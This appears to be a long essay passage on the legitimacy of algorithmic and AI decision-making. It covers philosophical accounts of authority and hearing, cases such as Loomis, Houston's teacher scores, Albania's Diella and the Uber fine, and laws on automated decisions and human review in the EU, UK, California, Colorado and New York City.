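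For many decisions, accuracy also means little until someone chooses which mistakes matter most. Suppose two bail tools each assess 1,000 defendants and are right about 800 of them. The first wrongly detains 150 people and wrongly releases 50, and the second does the reverse. They are equally accurate, but a defendant and a shopkeeper who has just been robbed might prefer different tools. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that reasonable people will disagree about this trade-off, because it depends on contested questions such as how badly prison damages someone's health and job prospects.

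### Authorisation by voters

One way to handle such disagreements is to use only "public reasons", which all reasonable citizens could accept. The political philosopher John Rawls proposed this standard for the essentials of a constitution. The standard could rule out a bail tool that counts a defendant's religion against him. But as Stone and Mittelstadt argue, it can't settle how many wrongful detentions to accept to prevent one wrongful release.

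Stone and Mittelstadt are more optimistic about voting, which gives citizens equal influence even when they still disagree. A legislature already allows insurers to sell policies, sets rules on capital and discrimination, and leaves individual premiums to the companies. It could similarly authorise a bail tool and limit wrongful detentions without voters or their representatives having to design the software. Real democracies fall short of equal influence, so Stone and Mittelstadt think such systems can confer legitimacy only to a degree.

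In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar explains more fully why authorisation matters. He asks whether power is used for the right ends, in the right way, and by people with the right to use it. A wise and kindly dictator might pass the first test, but citizens would still have good reason to overthrow him, because they could neither live as his equals nor govern themselves. Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) applies this to the technology companies that decided how phones would trace contacts during the Covid-19 pandemic. They may have balanced privacy and public health correctly, but he thinks the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries.

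Lazar also requires publicity, meaning that reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether officials are using power properly and with authority. He imagines a town that has a computer pick 100 litter constables in secret and keeps no record of its choices. If one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop, you can't tell whether that person is a constable or an impostor. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority.

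His real example is Robodebt, an Australian system that sent thousands of people notices demanding that they repay benefits. It calculated debts by spreading a person's income evenly over time. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they had no income and were entitled to benefits. The law didn't allow the government to calculate debts this way. People who received the notices saw only the debt, not the rule, which would have made the problem clear to anyone who understood it.

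Many people would rather have an accurate medical treatment that nobody can explain than a worse one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that medicine is a special case. Trials can show whether a treatment works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same result. A bail tool usually lacks these advantages. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the number of wrongful detentions is partly guesswork.

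Lazar thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the public, whose authority they use, and only secondarily to the person they decide about. An agency could therefore meet many of his theory's requirements by explaining its system as a whole. He also says people should see the reasons for a decision against them and be able to mount a defence, but other writers treat this as more central.

### Being heard and answered

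In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that government by a system hardly anyone understands would be less legitimate, even if an elected legislature had authorised it. He uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms shape decisions so heavily that people have little part in making or understanding them. His argument adapts an older one against rule by experts: even if the experts know best, people who can't follow their reasoning may reasonably refuse to be governed by it. Danaher doubts that human review would solve the problem, because the reviewers may not be able to follow a complex system either.

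The legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, thought that courts differ from other ways of deciding because the people affected by a case can present evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour. That opportunity means little unless the decision-maker responds to the arguments. Jeremy Waldron (2011), in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, adds that a hearing treats someone as a person with their own view of how the law applies to them, unlike a derelict house that a council is deciding whether to demolish.

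A simple risk score can't meet Fuller's standard, but a modern language model might, since it can read a claimant's argument, answer each point and change its conclusion. An agency could check whether arguments affect the model's decisions by removing the claimant's best argument from some closed files and running the model on them again. If the decisions never changed, the hearing would be a formality. Waldron's concern is harder to address, because it may matter that whoever answers the claimant is also a person.

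*The AI Judge*, a paper by the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira, takes the stricter view that a court can bind the parties only if a human judge has written reasons for the particular case and can defend them, according to Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026). He thinks statistical systems can't supply such reasons because they only find correlations. This objection is stronger against a risk score than against a language model's judgment, which at least includes a discussion of the case. The model's stated reasons may not be what decided the case, but the same is true of a judge who decides first and writes the justification afterwards.

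In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020) concluded that objections like these don't support a general right to have a human decide, beyond the rights that particular statutes grant. Human officials also make mistakes, have biases and conceal their reasons, and an appeal from a machine to a human can bring those faults back. He would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, meaning roughly one from a system that performs as it should. Improving the machine is a sensible remedy for bad decisions, but it doesn't help someone who objects that the machine's owner was never entitled to decide.

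In *Chief Justice Robots*, the American legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2019) proposes evaluating AI judges by their output. Evaluators would compare opinions written by an AI and by human judges without knowing which was which. If the AI's opinions persuaded them at least as well as an average judge's, Volokh would accept it as a judge however it worked inside, since nobody can inspect a human judge's brain either.

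Volokh's test covers reasons as well as results, which meets part of Fuller's concern. The evaluators would need the case files, though, because an opinion that leaves out awkward evidence can read better than one that addresses it. Passing would show only that the AI is fit for the job, so somebody with the authority to appoint judges would still have to appoint it. A legislature could, for example, authorise only AI judges that had passed a blind test.

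### Two American cases

The Houston school district evaluated teachers partly with a secret formula from the software company SAS that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. Their union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge ruled that a due process claim could go to trial, because teachers had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. The district didn't check them either. It had also told teachers that it couldn't correct one score without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which might change their colleagues' scores. The case settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

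In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a six-year prison sentence. At sentencing, the judge had mentioned a high-risk rating from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The defendant, Eric Loomis, had pleaded guilty to trying to flee the police and driving a car without its owner's permission. He could see his scores and check the answers used to produce them, but the company kept its method secret. The court held that judges may consider such a score but mustn't let it determine the sentence, and it required written warnings about the tool's limitations.

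The table applies four of the standards to both cases.

| Standard | Houston teachers | Loomis |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Unknown, since neither the teachers nor the district could check the scores | Unknown, since nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin |
| Democratic authorisation | The district had authority over its staff but couldn't explain the formula it used | The judge had authority to sentence, but a company chose how the tool weighed each factor |
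| Participation | Teachers couldn't effectively dispute a score | Loomis could dispute his answers and argue against the score, but not examine the method |
| Quality of the output | A number without reasons | A sentence with a judge's reasons |

Houston's system does badly by all four standards, mostly because of secrecy. A published formula that teachers could check might have been acceptable, so the case is better evidence against secret decisions than against automated ones.

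*Loomis* is harder, because a human judge heard the defendant and gave reasons. Under the court's rule, a sentence is safest on appeal if the judge says the score made little difference, so judges have a reason to play down its influence. The warnings also don't tell them how much to discount a score. The company behind COMPAS has power that no voter gave it. As Lazar notes, its head can influence decisions in many jurisdictions at once by telling its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

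### When the losing side accepts the result

Even a properly authorised decision leaves some people on the losing side. Political scientists call their acceptance of the result as legitimate "losers' consent", although nobody has to give permission. In an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could encourage this acceptance.

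The 181 participants voted on three proposals about work, such as raising the US federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. About half had previously talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. About half saw a display that placed the interviewed participants along a line from opposition to support and could listen to recordings of them describing relevant experiences. The AI conducted the interviews, predicted each person's position and chose the excerpts, but it did not decide anything. Everyone then learned that the vote had gone against them.

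Seeing the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the group had reached it by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, although this result was less certain (p = 0.06). Participants' support for the policies hardly changed, so they seem to have become more willing to accept losing the vote while still disagreeing with the other side.

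These figures apply to people who hadn't been interviewed. Among those who had, the display's effect on trust was 0.53 lower, at about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview made people feel more invested, so they minded more when they lost. This is discouraging for a government that wants to hear everyone's story and also show them the other side's. The interview made people feel more heard but did not, on average, significantly increase their trust.

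The researchers had also fixed the results. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a selection of participants who mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. One participant who hadn't seen the display correctly complained that the process was rigged. Another, who had seen it, doubted the percentages until hearing their own recording reassured them. Fixing the results was a reasonable way to study people on the losing side, but the display therefore increased trust in a rigged count. If Tyler is right that perceived legitimacy makes people comply, such a display would be as useful to a dishonest government as to an honest one.

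### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI virtual assistant called Diella would be the minister for public procurement. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) describes Diella's main task as independently assessing every bid for a government contract, to make tenders "100% free of corruption".

A year later, that role was still a plan. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that Diella would "eventually" help to monitor purchases and evaluate tenders, and that the government had yet to explain fully how. In November, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, from the Albanian news site 24 Orë, still called Diella a minister, but it was reporting on a video message that presented a procurement reform.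 Diella therefore does not yet show how people respond to an AI with ministerial power.

Prosecutors are now investigating the government agency that developed Diella. According to IntelliNews, they accuse its senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group, although nobody has been indicted and the contracts in question don't include Diella's development. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) remarks on the irony. Rama defended the project at the United Nations in September, and Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports his argument that it makes the state more accountable. In a separate dispute over consent, the actor Anila Bisha has sued the government, alleging that it used her face and voice for Diella without permission. The government denies the allegation.

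The government says that Diella's decisions will be auditable. An audit would help a losing bidder only if it also covered the people behind the software. Parliament can question a human minister and voters can remove the government that appointed her, but questioning Diella would reveal little about who wrote its criteria or who can change them. A company that could no longer bribe the officials who evaluate bids would have a reason to bribe the people who maintain the software instead.

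## When does the law require consent, refusal or human review?

Laws on automated decisions rarely require an organisation to get people's permission first. More often they let people object afterwards or require someone else to supervise the system. An early example is France's 1978 data protection law, which barred courts from assessing someone's behaviour solely by automated processing (Rijo 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The European Union extended the idea well beyond courts, and it now appears in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law.

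### Consent in European law

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision about a person that rests solely on automated processing and either has a legal effect or affects the person about as seriously. Cancelling someone's contract, for example, has a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of similarly serious effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

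An organisation may make such a decision in only three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it.
- The person has given explicit consent.

If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must also let the person involve a human, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable protections. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, which an organisation may use only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest.

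Consent is often the hardest of the three to rely on, because the GDPR requires it to be "freely given". The organisation must also be able to prove that the person consented, and must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. According to the GDPR's recitals, which explain its articles, consent isn't free if the person can't refuse without suffering for it. It is also unlikely to be free when there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly when the organisation is a public authority. European regulators take the same view of employers. If an applicant will be considered only if she ticks "I agree to automated screening", the employer can't safely rely on her consent.

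This standard is stricter than Wertheimer's account of coercion, because the imbalance is enough to make European regulators doubt the consent, even if there is no threat. An employer could still obtain valid consent by offering a human decision that took no longer and gave the same chance of a job. A benefits office could do the same, but it will usually look for authority in legislation instead, which is closer to the democratic authorisation that Stone and Mittelstadt favour.

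### The proposed change to Article 22

Private companies have a reason to prefer the contract exception, since it doesn't require them to ask anyone for consent. But the automated decision must be "necessary" for the contract, and a bank that could have a loan officer read each application will struggle to show that it needs software to decide alone.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to remove this difficulty as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposed wording, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The bank could then automate every loan decision without asking for consent. The proposal would leave Article 22's paragraph on safeguards unchanged, so a rejected borrower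 could still ask for human review afterwards.

A Council text of 20 February 2026 dropped the change. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). But by May the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had a text that again rewrote Article 22. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, reports that this text restored the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions and moved the point about contracts into a recital. A bank could cite a recital in court, but recitals don't bind judges as articles do. Barczentewicz favours the reform and regrets the move, because he thinks the point about contracts was the Commission's most useful clarification.

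Since 2017, European regulators have read the phrase "right not to be subject" as a prohibition, although it sounds like a right that a person has to claim. According to Barczentewicz, the EU's Court of Justice has endorsed that approach. A prohibition binds the bank whether or not a borrower objects, so it also protects borrowers who don't know about the right.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament also has a position. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a joint draft from two parliamentary committees that largely kept earlier safeguards on automated decisions. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects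 Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Until the two sides agree on a text, the existing Article 22 applies.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, from 5 February 2026. A British lender can now automate a significant decision without meeting one of the three exceptions, unless the decision uses sensitive data. The lender must still tell the borrower about the decision, let her respond, and allow her to contest it and obtain human intervention.

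### A right to refuse

California comes closest to a general opt-out. Its privacy regulator's rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" cover decisions about lending, housing, education, work and health care. From 1 January 2027, businesses subject to the state's consumer privacy act must tell people before using the technology for such a decision and, in principle, let them opt out.

The exceptions remove much of this right. A business needn't offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. An employer or college also needn't offer one if it uses the software only to assess how well applicants would perform, provided the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers assigning work and setting pay.

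The first exception may suit many people, since job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study valued an appeal slightly more than an opt-out. The hiring exception is harder to defend from an applicant's point of view, because an employer that meets its conditions doesn't have to offer an appeal or an opt-out, even to someone whose career the tool has assessed wrongly.

New York City gives job candidates even less protection. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using an automated hiring tool. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process or an accommodation. But the city's rules don't require the employer to provide a different process, so it may refuse a candidate's request for a human reviewer. Disability law may entitle some candidates to an accommodation,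 but not wanting to be judged by software isn't grounds for one.

### An appeal to a person

Colorado's SB 26-189, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, mainly regulates what happens after an unfavourable decision. It replaces a broader AI act from 2024. If a system materially influenced a decision to refuse someone a job, a loan or a home, the organisation must explain the decision, let the person correct wrong information about them, and offer human review as far as is commercially reasonable. That last condition could greatly limit human review, since an employer with 50,000 rejected applicants is likely to argue that reviewing them all is not reasonable.

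An appeal also comes too late to prevent some kinds of harm. Uber's drivers, for instance, lose their income as soon as the company blocks their accounts. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated blocks in which it found a "complete absence of human intervention". The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, summarises the decision in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers they flagged for suspected fraud, and blocked others temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings.

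Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. It also said its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding. The conduct dates from 2018 to 2022 (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*), and Uber may have changed its procedures since. A review after the block also wouldn't mean that a human had made the original decision.

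The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR, so companies have good reason to take Article 22 seriously. But the decision came six years after a French human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020, and the fine doesn't repay the earnings they lost in the meantime.

### An explanation

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Companies and customers disagreed for years about what this meant. A company could claim to have complied by publishing a vague paragraph about "various factors" or by sending a formula that no customer could follow.

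The Court of Justice settled part of this dispute on 27 February 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. It suggested that a company might instead explain how far the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. Counterfactual explanations of this kind raised fairness ratings in Henning and Langenbach's experiment.

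The ruling also requires a company that says an explanation would reveal a trade secret to give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information. A similar procedure could have helped the Houston teachers whose scores came from a secret formula.

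Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, which covers some decisions that a human makes with an AI's help. The right applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit, public benefits and courts. Someone who suffers a serious adverse decision based on such a system can ask the organisation what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. If a recruiter rejected a job applicant after reading an AI's score, the applicant could use this right even if the recruiter had really made the decision and the GDPR's Article 22 therefore didn't apply.

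### Oversight by others

Most of the AI Act's protections apply without the affected person doing anything. The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The design must also help these overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. An organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them.

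The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used for purposes such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance and to unprepared national authorities. The right to an explanation covers the same high-risk systems, so applicants are unlikely to get much use from it before December 2027.

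California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", also protects workers who make no request. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes it as prohibiting employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. Unlike a right of appeal that few people use, the act should benefit even workers who have never heard of it. But WilmerHale says state agencies or the attorney general will enforce it, so workers will depend on officials finding and pursuing violations.

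In New York City, an employer can't use a covered hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, but it doesn't examine whether the tool chooses good workers. California has also just created a framework for independent audits of AI, as Connecticut and Virginia did earlier.

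### When is a human signature only a formality?

A rule limited to decisions made "solely" by software gives organisations a reason to add a human who approves everything. European regulators anticipated this in their 2017 guidelines, which say that human involvement must be meaningful, not a token review. An employer is therefore still subject to Article 22 if it has a recruiter click "confirm" on a list of 500 rejections.

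The Court of Justice closed another gap in December 2023, when it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. If that were right, SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

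This reasoning could extend well beyond credit. In its American lawsuit, Workday denies having made the hiring decisions, but a European court could ask how heavily employers relied on its scores. The outcome would depend largely on whether an employer rejected everybody below a threshold or used the score as one of many considerations.

California's privacy rules contain the most specific test of human involvement. A human reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who spent 1.2 seconds on each case, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, could hardly have done that analysis. If the reviewer fails any of the three conditions, the rules treat the business as using software in place of a person, and the business has to follow them.

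The table compares the main laws. The last column shows what each one expects of the human.

| Law | Applies from | What people get | The human's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | No decision by software alone without a contractual need, legal authority or explicit consent | Must be meaningful, or the decision counts as automated |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | February 2026 | Notice, a chance to respond, and human intervention on request | Must be meaningful, or the decision counts as automated |
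| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Notice and, for many decisions, an explanation | Needs competence, training and authority |
| California privacy rules | January 2027 | Notice, information about the logic, and an opt-out or appeal, with exceptions for work and education | Must understand the output, analyse it and be able to change the decision |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | January 2027 | An explanation, correction of wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable | Doesn't exempt a decision that the system materially influenced |
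| California SB 947 | July 2027 | No discipline or dismissal by software alone | Must have a part in the decision |
| New York City Local Law 144 | July 2023 | Notice, a published bias audit, and a right to ask for another process | Can take the tool outside the law by giving other factors at least as much weight |

New York City's law is the easiest to avoid by having a person approve the decision. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to override human conclusions. An employer can therefore say that its recruiters weigh the score alongside everything else, which a candidate will find very hard to disprove. Colorado's law is harder to avoid, because an employer can't escape it simply by showing that a person made the final choice.

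Even California's test concerns what reviewers know and do. It doesn't require evidence that their oversight works, as Green wants. Regulators could get some of that evidence by mixing a few files with known mistakes into reviewers' work and counting how many they catch.

### The business case against opt-outs

Businesses object to opt-outs mainly because they have to pay for a second process. The recruitment company in the Philippines received 70,884 applications in about three months. If a tenth of those applicants had opted out of an automated decision, and a recruiter had needed 20 minutes for each, the reviews would have taken about 2,360 hours, more than one full-time recruiter works in a year. The company would also have had to keep recruiters available without knowing how many people would opt out.

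Appeals save money mainly when few people make them. About nine in ten of those applicants received no offer, so if a tenth of the unsuccessful ones had appealed, the company would have needed almost as many hours. Few people may appeal because most accept the result, or because the appeal is hard to find or seems hopeless, and a business has little financial reason to find out which.

A more principled objection is that two equally good candidates may get different answers depending on whether they chose to be assessed by software or by a recruiter. The recruiter may also be less accurate or more biased than the software, and the employer could then face a discrimination claim over a process the law required it to keep. With an appeal, everyone at least goes through the same first assessment, though the employer still has to make sure its reviewers apply the same standard.

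Some businesses also worry that dishonest people will be the first to opt out. Barczentewicz quotes a similar complaint about EU rules on access to people's devices, under which "fraudsters will then need to give their consent" before a company can act against them. The complaint is weaker against a right to a human decision. Uber could let software flag a driver who seems to be inventing journeys, then have a person check the evidence before blocking the account. That would cost more, and Uber might lose some money to fraud during the delay, but an honest driver flagged by mistake could keep working.

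Unclear rules add to the cost. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 partly because of what it called "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", according to WilmerHale. If an employer doesn't know how much a manager has to do before a dismissal no longer rests "solely" on software, it may spend heavily on lawyers or give up a useful tool. This is a good argument for a precise test like the one in California's privacy rules, but a weaker argument against human involvement itself, since a manager should usually have time to read the file before dismissing someone.
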